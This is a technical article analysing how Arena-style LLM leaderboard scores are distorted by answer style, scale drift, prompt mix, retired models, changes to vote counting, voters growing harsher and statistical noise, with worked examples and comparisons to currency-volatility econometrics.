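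None of the seven differences was statistically significant, and the results aren't fully independent because many of the same models appear in several tests. GPT-5.3, which moved most on the live board, was missing from the comparison with the Epoch index. A test of scientific knowledge also doesn't measure whether an answer is helpful. The results don't show that the plain ranking is better, but they don't support treating the controlled one as a purer measure of ability.

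A controlled score is therefore best read as an estimate of how a model would do against answers of the same length and formatting. Whether to use it depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone choosing a model for daily use will read its answers at their actual length and layout, so the plain score is closer to what that person will experience. Someone who wants to compare two models' knowledge, and who can ask either for short answers, has more reason to use the controlled score.

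### Changing the style and keeping the content

Leaderboard organisers could test whether formatting itself changes votes by removing it from a random half of a model's answers, then showing all the answers to voters against other models' answers as usual. The content would be the same in both halves on average, so any difference in win rate would be due to the formatting.

Showing voters the formatted and plain versions of one answer side by side would make the effect of formatting look larger than it is in ordinary battles, because voters would have nothing else to compare. Related models produce more lopsided votes than their scores imply for the same reason.

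The experiment would not need many votes. If formatting were worth 30 points, removing it from a model that wins half its battles would lower its win rate by about 4.3 percentage points. About 4,200 decisive votes, split equally between the two versions, would give an 80% chance of detecting this drop. Arena often collects that many on a single new model within weeks.

If formatted answers won no more often than plain versions of the same answers, the style coefficients would reflect some other merit that tends to accompany formatting, and style control would be removing quality from the scores. If the formatted versions won by the margin the coefficients predict, voters would be responding to the formatting itself.

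Even that result wouldn't prove that formatting is a bias, because a clearer layout may help the reader. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which headings and similar cues improved learning on average. To tell whether a layout is useful or merely attractive, an experimenter would also have to measure something other than the vote, such as how quickly readers found a fact or whether they could use it later.

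The effect of length is harder to test because adding words nearly always adds content. An experimenter could pad an answer with repetition or condense it while keeping every fact, but this would measure voters' taste for padding or brevity, which is not quite the same as their taste for a longer explanation.

LMSYS announced in 2024 that it planned randomised trials of length and formatting. In September 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues were still urging arenas to run controlled experiments on presentation. They recommend publishing the plain and adjusted rankings side by side until such experiments settle the question.

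### House style in a leaderboard's history

A company can change its models' plain scores by changing their style, without changing their abilities. If a new version gives the same advice as its predecessor, but its answers are on average half a standard deviation longer relative to those of its opponents, its plain score rises by 0.5 × 0.249 × 174, or about 22 points, using the 2024 coefficient. That is slightly more than the frontier series gained between August and November 2026. Companies do adjust a model's style separately from its public release, as with the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which was tuned for conversation.

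Small increases in length add up over successive models. If ten leading models in a row each average a tenth of a standard deviation longer than the one before, each step adds only about 4 points to the plain series, too few to notice, but the whole sequence adds 43. The models of any one month may all write at similar length, so comparisons between them look fair, but the increase stays in the series because the leaderboard links each generation to the previous one.

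The controlled series can instead understate the improvement. If the new version's answers are longer because it now explains its reasoning, and voters value the explanations, the fit may subtract some or all of the 22 points. If half of the effect of length is real quality, for example, the plain score overstates the improvement by 11 points and the controlled score understates it by 11.

A model's true score may lie outside the range between these two scores, because a new version may gain votes through a warmer tone or more varied vocabulary, which neither score corrects for. If voters' tastes change, a single set of coefficients will also correct too much in some periods and too little in others.

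The two published score histories can still help explain a particular rise. If a model's plain and controlled scores exceed its predecessor's by about the same amount, longer answers and more formatting can't account for the improvement. If the plain score rises by 20 points and the controlled score by 5, the remaining 15 came with a change in measured style. Whether those 15 points count as progress depends on why the answers changed, and finding that out requires reading them.

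## Changes in the rating scale over time

A model's Arena score can also change when the model and its writing style stay the same. This can happen through scale drift, a change over time in what a given score means. Drift matters little on any one day, because all of that day's scores come from the same fit. But a leaderboard's history combines scores from different days, so drift can look like progress or decline.

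### The model that never moves

Votes determine only the differences between models' scores, so each new fit needs a rule for setting the zero point. In its analysis of votes from 2025, LMArena fixed the score of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral, at 1,114 points, which it says makes scores from different periods comparable.

That is true only if Mixtral is an equally strong opponent in every period. Suppose users start asking harder questions, and Mixtral loses 10 points relative to every other model. Its score is fixed, so all the others rise by 10. The gaps between the other models don't change, but the frontier series rises 10 points even though no model improved.

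Random error in the anchor model's record has the same effect. Fitting each month's votes separately gives Mixtral a margin of error of about ±22 points in a month when it has 1,000 votes, and that error moves every other score together. When scores from two such months are compared, the anchor alone adds about ±30 points of uncertainty. Fitting all the votes at once makes the anchor much steadier, but once the anchor model leaves the site, its position depends entirely on old votes and on the chain of opponents linking it to newer models.

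A leaderboard could instead hold the average rating of the models currently being compared at a fixed value. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, measured how fast that average otherwise rises. They fitted one set of ratings to 1.8 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 fixed at 1,000. The average rating of the models in each month's battles rose from 823 to 1,067. By the end of that period, models that rated above every model of May 2023 filled 80% of the places in battles.

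| Rule | GPT-4 (June 2023 version) against the May 2023 pool | The same model against the August 2024 pool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 fixed at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pool average fixed at 1,000 | 1,177 | 933 |

Under the second rule, an unchanged model loses about 16 points a month because its competitors improve. A frontier series on that scale would show only the leader's advantage over the field, and would stay flat if the field improved as fast as the leader.

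Chen and colleagues also express the rise as a win rate. A model drawn at random from the battles of August 2024 should win about 78% of the time against one drawn from May 2023. That win rate corresponds to a lead of 220 points, less than the 245 points by which they say the average rating rose. The figures differ because they averaged the expected win rate over all possible pairings. Win rates can't exceed 100%, so lopsided pairings add less to the average win rate than to the average rating gap.

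Changes to the zero of the scale cannot fully explain how Arena scores have moved. Between two retrievals of the scores for the CHARM paper, one model's score rose by 43 points and another's by 62. A new zero would have added the same number to both, so the 19-point difference must have come from new votes or from a different way of computing the scores.

### Different prompts, different strengths

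A single score averages over all the prompts users send, so it changes when the mix of prompts changes. Suppose model A wins 65% of its coding battles against model B but only 45% of the others. If 20% of prompts are about coding, A wins 49% overall and is 7 rating points behind. If coding rises to 30%, A wins 51% and is 7 points ahead, although neither model has changed.

Arena's prompts have changed by more than that in some respects. Singh and colleagues found that prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The Russian share grew from 1% to 8.8% in the first year and reached 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese prompts rose from 5–7% in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena opened a Chinese leaderboard, then fell to 6.2% in January 2025. The rise and fall in Chinese prompts would first have helped models that are strong in Chinese and then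 hurt them.

LMArena studied 140,000 conversations from 17 April to 25 July 2025 and reported many more hard prompts and coding prompts than before, and fewer that involved mathematics, creative writing or following precise instructions. It attributes most of the fall in instruction-following prompts to its switch to a different AI model for sorting prompts into categories.

A rough check is possible because LMArena publishes each sorting model's precision (the share of its labels that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). The number of labels per true case is recall divided by precision.

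| Category | Labels per true case, old sorting model | New sorting model | Change with identical prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 1.57 | 0.79 | −50% |
| Hard prompts | 0.63 | 0.76 | +20% |
| Mathematics | 1.12 | 1.08 | −4% |
| Creative writing | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0% |

The new sorting model would have halved the instruction-following category even if users' prompts had not changed. It would also have labelled a fifth more prompts as hard, so part of that increase is probably an artefact too. The decline in creative writing is not an artefact of the new model. These figures are approximate because they come from a small test set whose "true" labels are the votes of four other AI models.

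The most obvious correction is to fit each category separately and combine the results in fixed proportions, much as statistical offices track prices with a fixed basket of goods. In the example above, A would stay 7 points behind B. But this requires each category to mean the same thing at every date. In October 2025 Arena also tightened its definition of a coding prompt to exclude text that only looked like code. It applied the new rule to old votes as well, which keeps the coding series consistent but makes it different from the one readers saw before.

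### Later votes in the same conversation

The interface that Arena launched on 27 May 2025 changed how battles work. After a vote, the user can ask a follow-up question, and the site draws two new models to answer it. Both models receive the winning answer as part of the conversation so far. If the user voted for a tie or for "both are bad", each new model instead receives the previous answer from its own side of the screen.

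A vote's evaluation order is its place in the voting session. The leaderboard counts every vote, whatever its order. In LMArena's data, about 70% of votes were first votes, and the highest order was 118.

Some models do better in later votes than in first votes, and others do worse. When LMArena added later votes to a fit that had used only first votes, the scores of all Gemini models fell. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 also fell notably, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick rose. Since later votes make up about 30% of the total, a model that is 30 points weaker in them scores about 9 points lower overall.

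In battles where the previous winning answer had also come from a Gemini model, LMArena found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's results declined much less between the first vote and the second, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's declined even less. LMArena suggests that Gemini models do better when they continue a conversation that consists mainly of Gemini answers.

Voters' taste is another possible reason. Everyone in the restricted group had just preferred a Gemini answer, so the group contains more people who like Gemini's answers in general. Comparing it with the full group mixes the effect of the earlier text with the effect of taste. To separate them, the site would have to choose at random which of the two earlier answers to pass on. Under the same restriction, the win rates of OpenAI's models sometimes rose and sometimes fell in later votes.

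Whatever the cause, the new interface moved the scores of Gemini models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in opposite directions without a new release from either company. On a plot of scores through the summer of 2025, this shift would look like a change in the models' relative strength.

### Models that stop playing

Models still on the site are tested on the new mix of prompts, but the records of retired models reflect only the old mix. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, while its official list of retired models had 47. The policy at the time allowed Arena to retire a model after 3,000 votes if its maker had released two newer models in the same series, or if more than three companies offered better models at the same price or less.

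To see what retirement does to the scores, they ran a simulation:

1. Four imaginary models, A to D, compete on two kinds of task, and their chances of winning depend on the task. B has a 90% chance of beating D on the first kind and a 20% chance on the second.
2. In the first phase, of 1,000 battles, most prompts are of the first kind.
3. In the second phase, also of 1,000 battles, the mix shifts gradually toward the second kind.
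4. In one scenario all four models play throughout. In the other, D retires after the first phase.
5. The Bradley-Terry model is then fitted to the full record of each scenario.

Retiring D moved A and D down the ranking and B and C up, compared with the first scenario.

To see why, suppose there are only B and D, and they meet 100 times in each phase, with only the first kind of task in the first phase and only the second kind in the second. If D stays, B wins 90 battles in the first phase and 20 in the second, or 55% overall, which gives it a lead of 35 points. If D retires after the first phase, B has won 90 of their 100 battles and leads by 382 points. In the full example, those wins also continue to raise B's rating relative to A and C.

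Few real pairs would reverse so sharply, and with hundreds of opponents, retiring one model changes the others' ratings much less than it does among four models. The simulation therefore shows how retirement can change a ranking, but it gives little indication of how large the effect is on Arena. Singh and colleagues also treat the ranking without retirement as the true one, which is questionable. In the simplified version, that ranking puts B 35 points ahead of D, although D wins 80% of their battles on the tasks users currently set. Pooling votes from both phases gives an average over the whole period, whether or not any model retires.

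Arena's reweighting corrects for how many battles a retired model fought, but it can't supply battles on prompts the model never received.

Retirement also weakens the links between old and new models. Singh and colleagues cite Lester Ford's 1957 proof that Bradley-Terry scores have definite values only if, for every way of dividing the models into two groups, each group has won at least one battle against the other. If new models had won every battle against old ones, moving the two groups further apart would always improve the fit, so the gap between them would have no finite value.

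A rating gap becomes unreliable well before that point. If an old model wins 10 of 1,000 battles against a new one, it is 798 points behind. With 7 wins it would be 861 points behind, and with 13 it would be 752 behind, yet a difference of three wins is ordinary chance. Direct battles between models of very different strength therefore give a poor estimate of the distance between them. A leaderboard estimates it better through intermediate models, which must stay on the site long enough to battle both older and newer models.

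### New rules for counting votes

Arena has also changed which votes it counts and how it counts them. The table lists the changes since early 2025 that could affect text scores, and one that affected other boards.

| Date | Change | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Between late February and mid-July 2025 | Style control probably becomes the default on the text board | Lower scores for models with long, heavily formatted answers |
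| 14 July 2025 | Stronger filters for repeated prompts and for prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity | Repeated-prompt filter removes about 10% of votes; Arena labels under 4% of votes as attempts to learn a model's identity |
| 23 July 2025 | Reweighting of rarely drawn pairs | Wider intervals and more ties in rank |
| 17 September 2025 | Filter for voters with anomalous habits | Probably slightly wider gaps between models |
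| 13 January 2026 | New data pipeline that applies the filters more consistently | Little change in ranks; larger changes in score where votes are few |
| 12 May 2026 | Votes from battles within ordinary chats count, with corrections for position and for models from the same company | Slight shifts over about a month |
| 12 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5's scores use only votes from 1 July onward on the code, vision, document and search boards | No change announced for the text board |

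The September 2025 filter should widen score gaps because arbitrary votes pull every result toward an even split. Arena has not published how much any of these changes moved individual scores.

The May 2026 change deserves the most attention. Arena began counting the new votes that day, and over the following month it also added votes of the same kind from March to May. The scores of models active in the spring therefore changed gradually after the announcement, so a copy of the board from April will differ from one from July in ways that can't be traced to a release or a single date.

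These votes may also stretch the scale. Arena discards a battle in an ordinary chat if the user skips the vote, so every vote it counts from these chats has a winner, whereas regular battles can end in ties. Suppose a model wins 60% of decisive votes against a rival, a lead of 70 points. If 23% of their regular battles have no winner, its measured lead is 54 points. If a fifth of their votes then came from ordinary chats, the lead would become 57. This assumes that users who see no difference skip the vote. If they pick a side at random instead, the scale doesn't change.

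The changelog begins in July 2025, and LMArena commits to recording all changes to its method only from September of that year. Earlier changes are harder to reconstruct. In the public code behind the battle page, Chen and colleagues found 56 changes between May 2023 and August 2024, eleven of which involved at least 50 lines. That record covers what voters saw, but not every decision about which votes to count.

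The cleanest remedy is to recompute the entire history with one method whenever the method changes. Arena took a similar approach on its newer board for agents when it redefined two measures in autumn 2026, announcing that it would publish past scores under the new definitions. For the text board, outsiders can run LMArena's public code on released votes to check how a change of method works, but they cannot rebuild the board because the company releases only a fraction of the votes.

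### Voters who become harder to please

The people who vote can change too. Chen and colleagues tested this by following pairs of models that did not change. They counted a model as frozen if its maker published it as a fixed, dated version or released its weights as a single file, and they excluded names that could refer to a changing model. This left 106 models in 2,231 pairs, with 1,260,967 blind votes.

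Their main measure was the share of votes for "both are bad". They gave each pair of models its own baseline and estimated how the share changed from month to month relative to that baseline. A pair of weak models may draw many such votes in every month, but the baseline accounts for that, so only changes within the same pair count toward the trend.

The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. Fourteen pairs met often in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The estimate depends on many overlapping pairs, because few pairs lasted the whole period and 92% of the votes date from 2024.

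Harder prompts do not seem to fully explain the rise. It was still 1.63 points a month after controlling for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty, and 1.30 among easy English prompts with a single exchange. Changes in how companies run their models do not seem to fully explain it either, since it also appeared among open-weight models (2.12) and among models whose answers kept a stable length (1.16). The battle page changed often, but the share of "both are bad" votes jumped no more at the eleven large changes than at arbitrary dates.

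Individual voters became harsher over time. When Chen and colleagues compared each voter only with themselves, among 24,508 voters active for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair at least a month apart, the estimate was 2.30 points a month, though with a standard error of 0.68. Newcomers also started out harsher, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. The log identifies voters by network address, so some may be several people who share a connection.

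Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to people getting used to better AI in general and judging old models against it. The timing fits, but the average quality of Arena's models rose almost linearly over the period, so anything else that grew steadily would fit as well. Voters may also have become better at spotting mistakes without expecting more, and this too would make them judge an unchanged model more harshly.

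### Why rankings survive and absolute ratings do not

A simple model of a vote explains what harsher voters do to a rating. Let q_A and q_B be the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it, and r the lowest quality that the voter will accept. Then

- the voter chooses "both are bad" if the better of q_A and q_B is below r;
- otherwise the voter chooses A if q_A is greater than q_B, and B if it is smaller.

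A voter who raises the threshold r rejects more pairs of answers without choosing a winner, but still prefers the same answer in the remaining pairs. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to decisive votes uses only the comparison between the two answers, so the threshold has no direct effect on the model.

The battles that drop out are those with two poor answers, which could have an indirect effect if the stronger model wins these more or less often than the rest. In practice, the higher-rated model's share of decisive votes was stable in 2024, at 66.5%, with a trend of 0.00 percentage points a month and a standard error of 0.13. Over the 7.4 months of data, the 95% interval for the change runs from −1.9 to +1.9 percentage points. On Arena's scale, an average win rate of 66.5% is a gap of 119 rating points, so the data rule out a change in the gap of more than about 15 rating points in either direction.

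The relative verdicts were less stable in 2023. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 percentage points from its May level, and from December it stayed 4 to 6 points below it. This decline is based on few votes for a small set of early models, but if it was real, the same models were further apart on the scale in May 2023 than a year later. A 160-point rating gap, which corresponds to a 71.5% win rate, would have shrunk to 119 points.

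Scores that include votes without a winner are less protected from changes in how often voters pick one. Chen and colleagues count both ties and "both are bad" as half a win for each model in their ratings. During 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 percentage points within fixed pairs, almost entirely replacing decisive votes. If decisive votes fall from 70.5% to 56.5% of the total, the measured lead of a model that wins 66.5% of them throughout shrinks from 82 points to 66, because the additional half-wins pull the two models' scores together.

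This squeeze mainly affects pairs of old models. The share of "both are bad" votes across all battles changed little, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, because much better models replaced the old ones as standards rose. Gaps between the models that were current at each date were therefore squeezed by about the same amount. The risk is greater for an old model that stays on the site for years, as a good anchor model must.

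Absolute ratings have no such protection. A company that tracked how often people accepted one fixed model's answers would have seen rejections rise at a rate of about 21 percentage points a year, and might have concluded that a software update had damaged the model. The same problem affects the human judgements that companies use in training. A similar voter in 2024 might have rejected an answer marked acceptable in 2023, so pooling labels from the two years mixes two standards.

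In its account of a 2026 conference talk on Arena, AI Engineer (2026) notes that preferring one answer to another does not establish that either is good. Arena's only way of recording that neither is good is the "both are bad" button, whose meaning changes over time. A high score shows that voters prefer a model to its rivals, but it does not measure how often the model's answers are good enough.

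### Frozen reference models

Chen and colleagues propose keeping some frozen models in the battles to measure the drift. They tested the method on 18 such models with at least 10,000 votes each. For each model, they used only pairs that did not include it to estimate how the share of "both are bad" votes changed from month to month, then subtracted those changes from the model's own results.

Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting worse, and rejections rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. After it, the average rise was 0.19. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall, so the correction removes the shared drift but can leave a model's individual trend. This is useful because such a trend might come from a real change in how a company runs the model.

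The same idea would help with relative scores. A single anchor model can't be used to detect drift in the scale, because its score is fixed. If several frozen models stay in the comparisons, drift can show up as a change in the gaps between their scores, since the only possible causes are the prompts, the voters, the method or chance. Averaging their scores also gives a more stable zero point. One reference model with 1,000 votes a month has a margin of error of about ±22 points, while the average of ten such models has one of about ±7, if their errors are independent.

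Ten references would need at most 10,000 battles a month, a little over 2% of the roughly 430,000 votes a month that Arena's text board gained between August and November 2026. Fixed pairs of prompts and answers would be a stricter test, because frozen models still receive new questions. But fixed pairs would measure only how voters judge old answers to old questions.

Correcting for drift is not always right. If people now need more from an AI model than they did in 2023, an unchanged model should score lower on a measure of current satisfaction. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing scores against both a fixed standard and the current one, side by side.

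Reference models also become less useful over time. Companies eventually shut down old models they host, so open-weight models are safer references. As the field improves, a reference loses nearly every battle, and each loss adds little information. A leaderboard would have to add new references while the old ones still win sometimes, and keep both until enough votes link them.

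## How these errors look like volatility and jumps

A plot of a leaderboard's history is a single line, but several things move it. For model i on date t, the published score is roughly

score(i, t) = strength(i) + scale(t) + style(i) + selection(i, t) + error(i, t).

Strength is constant for a frozen model and is what someone plotting progress wants to see. The scale term is the same for all models on a given date. Style covers the effects of length and formatting. Selection is the expected gain from luck in best-of-N selection, which fades as new votes arrive. Error is the remaining random variation from the votes, which averages zero.

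While one frozen model leads the board, only scale, selection and error can move the line. All five parts can change on the day a new model takes the lead.

Suppose a new model enters at 1,530 and replaces a leader at 1,500. Of the 30-point gain, 12 points come from greater strength, 8 from longer answers, 7 from selection and 3 from lucky votes. Six months later, fresh votes have reduced the selection gain to 1 point and the lucky votes to zero, while a new counting rule has added 5 points to every score, so the model now scores 1,526. The plot shows a jump of 30 points and a slow loss of 4, but the only change in strength was a gain of 12.

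### Fresh errors at every date

Random error is the easiest part to follow through a series. Suppose an analyst fits each week's votes separately, the leader never improves, and each weekly score has a standard error of 5 points, which takes about 4,800 votes. The change from one week to the next is the new error minus the old one. The two errors are independent, so their variances add:

variance of a change = 5² + 5² = 50, and its standard deviation is 7.1 points.

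Analysts usually annualize weekly volatility by multiplying it by √52, the square root of the number of weeks in a year. This gives an annual volatility of 51 points for a model that never changed.

The multiplication is valid only if successive changes are uncorrelated, but these are negatively correlated. A lucky week raises one change and lowers the next by the same amount, so neighbouring changes have a covariance of −25 and a correlation of −25/50, or −0.5. When the analyst adds up a year of changes, every error except the first and last cancels, so the standard deviation of the total is 7.1 points, the same as for a single week's change.

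| Dates used | Changes per year | Volatility of one change | Naive yearly volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 52 | 7.1 | 51 |
| Monthly | 12 | 7.1 | 24 |
| Quarterly | 4 | 7.1 | 14 |
| Yearly | 1 | 7.1 | 7 |

If real strength also moves each week, independently of the errors, the fraction of the variance in weekly changes that is noise equals −2 times the correlation between neighbouring changes. For example, real weekly changes with a standard deviation of 5 points would bring the correlation to −0.33, so two-thirds of the variance would be noise. A year of weekly data estimates the correlation to within about ±0.28, which is enough to tell −0.5 from zero, but twelve monthly changes estimate it only to within about ±0.57, which is too imprecise to tell them apart.

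A standard error of 5 points may also be too small. Bakshi and colleagues found excess variance in Arena votes of 71% in the 2023–24 data and 13% in 2025. If all of that excess were luck that changes from week to week, the standard error would be 6.5 points in 2023–24 and 5.3 in 2025, and the weekly volatility would be 9.2 and 7.5. Some of the excess may instead come from pairs of models that the Bradley-Terry model describes badly, and that error would vary less from week to week.

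### The same problem in currency prices

Financial econometricians encountered this effect when they began recording prices every few seconds. *High-Frequency Data and Volatility in Foreign-Exchange Rates* (Zhou, 1996) studied a year of quotes from the Reuters news service, including 1,472,032 for the German mark against the dollar. Successive changes in that rate had a correlation of −0.45. Zhou proposed that each quote is the true price plus an error, so a change over a very short interval is mostly the difference between two errors. One source of error was traders who kept sending slightly different quotes, even when the market hadn't moved, to keep their bank's name on the screen.

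The mark against the yen had only 158,958 quotes and a correlation of −0.11. By the rule above, noise made up about 90% of the variance in the mark–dollar changes but only about 21% in the mark–yen changes. The price has more time to move when quotes are further apart, while the error in each quote stays about the same size.

Econometricians call this error market microstructure noise. Zhang, Mykland and Aït-Sahalia (2003), in *A Tale of Two Time Scales*, derived its effect on the usual estimate of volatility, the sum of squared changes. If a period contains n changes, and each observation has an independent error with variance s², then on average

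sum of squared changes = true variation + 2ns².

The second term grows in proportion to the number of observations, so when observations are frequent enough, the sum mostly measures noise. For Zhou's mark–dollar data, the naive sum gives a volatility of about 32% a year, while his preferred correction gives about 12%.

Later studies found the predicted pattern in other markets. *State Space Model of Realized Volatility* (2024) used dollar–yen rates from 2009 to 2016. As the interval between prices fell from 30 minutes to 30 seconds, the average volatility estimate rose in proportion to the number of observations. *Analysis of Realized Volatility in Two Trading Sessions* (2013) found the same pattern in Japanese shares, where a constant plus a term proportional to 1/interval fitted the estimates well.

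The simplest remedy is to use fewer dates. *How Often to Sample a Continuous-Time Process* (Ait-Sahalia, 2005) shows that if an analyst ignores the noise, sampling more often than some optimal frequency makes the estimate worse. But sampling a price every five minutes when trades arrive every second discards 299 prices in 300, and the paper argues that it is better to model the noise and use all the data.

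Two methods do this, and both also work on a leaderboard with separately fitted scores. Zhou's method takes each squared change and adds the product of that change with the one before it and with the one after it. In the weekly example, the three terms average 50, −25 and −25. They sum to zero, which is correct for a model that never changed.

Zhang and colleagues' method compares two sampling frequencies. Suppose the squared changes in a year of scores add up to 3,000 with weekly dates and 600 with quarterly dates. The formula gives

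true variation + 104s² = 3,000

true variation + 8s² = 600.

Subtracting gives s² = 25, so the standard error is 5 points. The true variation is 400, or 20 points a year. Using the weekly figures alone would have given 55 points a year.

A currency analyst has over a million changes, but a year of leaderboard data has only 52 weekly changes and four quarterly ones. A sum of four squared changes is typically off by about 70%, so this correction is unreliable with one year of data. Zhang and colleagues reduce the error by averaging over every possible set of sparse dates, which for quarterly spacing means all 13 possible starting weeks.

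### Errors that overlap

Arena's published scores violate the assumption of independent errors behind these corrections, because each fit uses all the votes collected so far, as LMSYS described in 2024. Consecutive weekly scores therefore share most of their votes and most of their error.

Suppose a model has n₁ votes and a standard error of s₁ on one date, and n₂ votes and a standard error of s₂ on a later one. In the later score the old votes have a weight of n₁/n₂. The covariance of the two errors is therefore (n₁/n₂) × s₁², which equals s₂², because the squared standard error is inversely proportional to the number of votes. The variance of the change is then

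s₁² + s₂² − 2s₂² = s₁² − s₂².

Independent errors would give s₁² + s₂². The difference is large for a model that has many votes and gains a few more. The table shows a model that does not change, starts with 4,800 votes and gains 400 a week.

| Votes at the start of the week | Standard error | Volatility of the week's change | If the errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
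| 15,200 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 25,200 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| Whole year | | 4.5 | 32 |

An analyst who treated the published standard errors as independent would expect noise alone to produce 32 points of yearly volatility, when it actually produces 4.5. Subtracting this overestimated noise from the observed variance would hide real movement. Suppose the scale really shifts by about 2 points a week. In the first week, the variance of the change is 5.9, with 4 from the real shift and 1.9 from noise. Subtracting the 48 that independent errors would contribute leaves −42. A variance can't be negative, but the analyst could mistake this result for proof that nothing had moved.

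The correlation test also fails when votes accumulate. Each change then comes only from the newest votes, so neighbouring changes are uncorrelated even if they are all noise. Zero correlation on such a board is therefore not evidence that the movements are real. A better test compares each change with √(s₁² − s₂²). If a model with 25,000 votes moves by 3 points in a week, vote luck is a very unlikely cause, and the analyst should look for a change in the scale or the counting rules.

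The formula is only approximate for Arena, which reweights battles and sometimes removes old votes, but it explains why an established model's score moves so little from week to week. Pooling old and new votes also hides real changes. If a company improves a model by 20 points without changing its name, and the model already has 10,000 votes, its pooled score will rise by only 5.7 points, spread over ten weeks and 4,000 new votes.

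The frontier series picks up a new error whenever a new model takes the lead, because the new leader's score is based on different votes. Suppose every leader enters with a standard error of 5 points and has reduced it to 3 by the time another model replaces it. The change of leader contributes an error variance of 5² + 3² = 34, and the drift in the new leader's score contributes 5² − 3² = 16, for a total of 50 per leader. With eight changes of leader in a year, sampling error in the votes adds a variance of 400, or a volatility of 20 points a year, whether the analyst samples the board daily or monthly. This noise grows with the number of leaders, rather than with the number of observations as it does in currency data.

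### Unequal errors and false jumps

Vote counts differ between models and dates, so some score changes are much noisier than others. Suppose half the changes in a series have a standard deviation of 3 points and the other half 15 points. If errors are independent, scores based on about 27,000 votes would produce the first kind of change, and scores based on about 1,070 votes would produce the second. Each kind follows a normal distribution, and the series contains no jumps.

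The mixture still has fat tails, meaning that extreme changes are more common than in a normal distribution with the same overall spread. The usual measure is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the changes divided by the square of their variance, if their mean is zero. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. For the mixture it is

3 × [(3⁴ + 15⁴)/2] / [(3² + 15²)/2]² = 3 × 25,353 / 13,689 ≈ 5.6.

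The mixture's overall standard deviation is 10.8 points, so a detector that reports changes larger than three standard deviations has a threshold of about 32 points. About 1.5% of changes exceed it, compared with 0.27% for a normal distribution. In weekly data, that produces a false jump roughly every 15 months instead of every seven years. An analyst who estimated the standard deviation from a quiet stretch of the series would get 3 points, set the threshold at 9, and report more than a quarter of all changes as jumps.

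Zhou's hourly mark–dollar changes had a kurtosis of 7.24. After he divided each change by the estimated volatility of its hour, the kurtosis fell to 3.28. For the yen against the dollar, it fell from 9.15 to 3.63. He concluded that the fat tails came mainly from changing volatility. The test is somewhat biased toward that conclusion, because a real jump raises the estimated volatility of its hour, so the division shrinks the jump.

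A leaderboard analyst can avoid this bias because the expected noise in a change depends on the vote counts, not on the change itself. Dividing each change by its own standard error also finds jumps that a single threshold misses. A 20-point change is 1.3 standard errors in the noisy half of the series and 6.7 in the quiet half, but it falls below a 32-point threshold in both.

Kurtosis alone can't separate real jumps from uneven noise. A frontier series that gains exactly 10 points in each of eight weeks of the year, and stays flat in the other 44, moves only by jumps. Its kurtosis around its average weekly gain is 4.7, lower than that of the mixture, which has no jumps.

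### The top score is a maximum

The frontier series also has an upward bias, because the model with the highest score probably had good luck. If ten equally strong models each have a standard error of 3 points, the leader's score is too high by 1.54 × 3 = 4.6 points on average. A company that picks the best of ten identical private variants gets the same bias, but here the reader makes the selection by looking at the top row. A model can benefit from both kinds of luck if a company chose it from many variants and it then leads a crowded board.

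This bias changes over time, which creates movement in the series. If all ten models collect four times as many votes, their standard errors fall to 1.5 and the expected bias falls to 2.3 points. The frontier drops by 2.3 points although no model has become worse. The original leader falls further, by about 3.5 points on average, because the early votes that favored it are now only a quarter of its total. Another model will often have taken the lead by then, and the plot does not show that the two were equal all along.

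New entrants have the opposite effect, raising the expected top score slightly even when none is better than the existing models. If ten more models of the same strength join with standard errors of 3 points, the expected top score rises by about another point.

The bias is small when one model is clearly ahead. If the leader is truly 10 points stronger than each of nine rivals, and all ten have standard errors of 3, the top score is biased upward by only about 0.1 points. The bias depends on how many models could plausibly be first, which readers can estimate by counting the models whose best rank on Arena is 1. If there is only one, the bias is probably small, but if there are eight, the top score is probably a few points too high.

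### Why false steps gather at release dates

Selection, style effects and new random error all enter the frontier series on the day a new leader joins the leaderboard, which is also when a real advance would appear.

Random error can make a new model appear to jump ahead of the leader. If a new model with 1,000 votes is exactly as strong as the current leader, whose standard error is 2 points, it will score at least 10 points above the leader about 18% of the time. With 5,000 votes, the figure is 3%. Releases also come in groups. Arena added five models from DeepSeek, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic to its text board on 25 September 2026. If five new models with 1,000 votes each were all as strong as the leader, at least one would appear to beat it by 10 points or more about 64% of the time.

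Selection makes such steps larger and then reverses them. In the earlier example of 27 identical variants, the winner's excess fell from 12.7 points at entry to 1.3 after many fresh votes. If a series of equally strong leaders were all selected this way, each would enter 11.4 points above its predecessor, whose own excess had mostly gone, and then lose 11.4 points over the following months. The frontier would have no trend, but a detector with a 10-point threshold would count a jump at every release. It would never count the declines, because each is spread over many weeks.

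An analyst can look for this sawtooth by averaging many models' scores one, four and twelve weeks after release. Without selection, luck at entry should average out across models, so an average decline would point to selection. It is safer to include every new model in the analysis, because models included only for reaching first place will decline for that reason too.

Style effects last until voters' tastes change, so a model would keep the 22 points it could gain from answers half a standard deviation longer. An analyst who followed up after twelve weeks would see a stable step and mistake it for progress, unless they also checked the style-controlled score.

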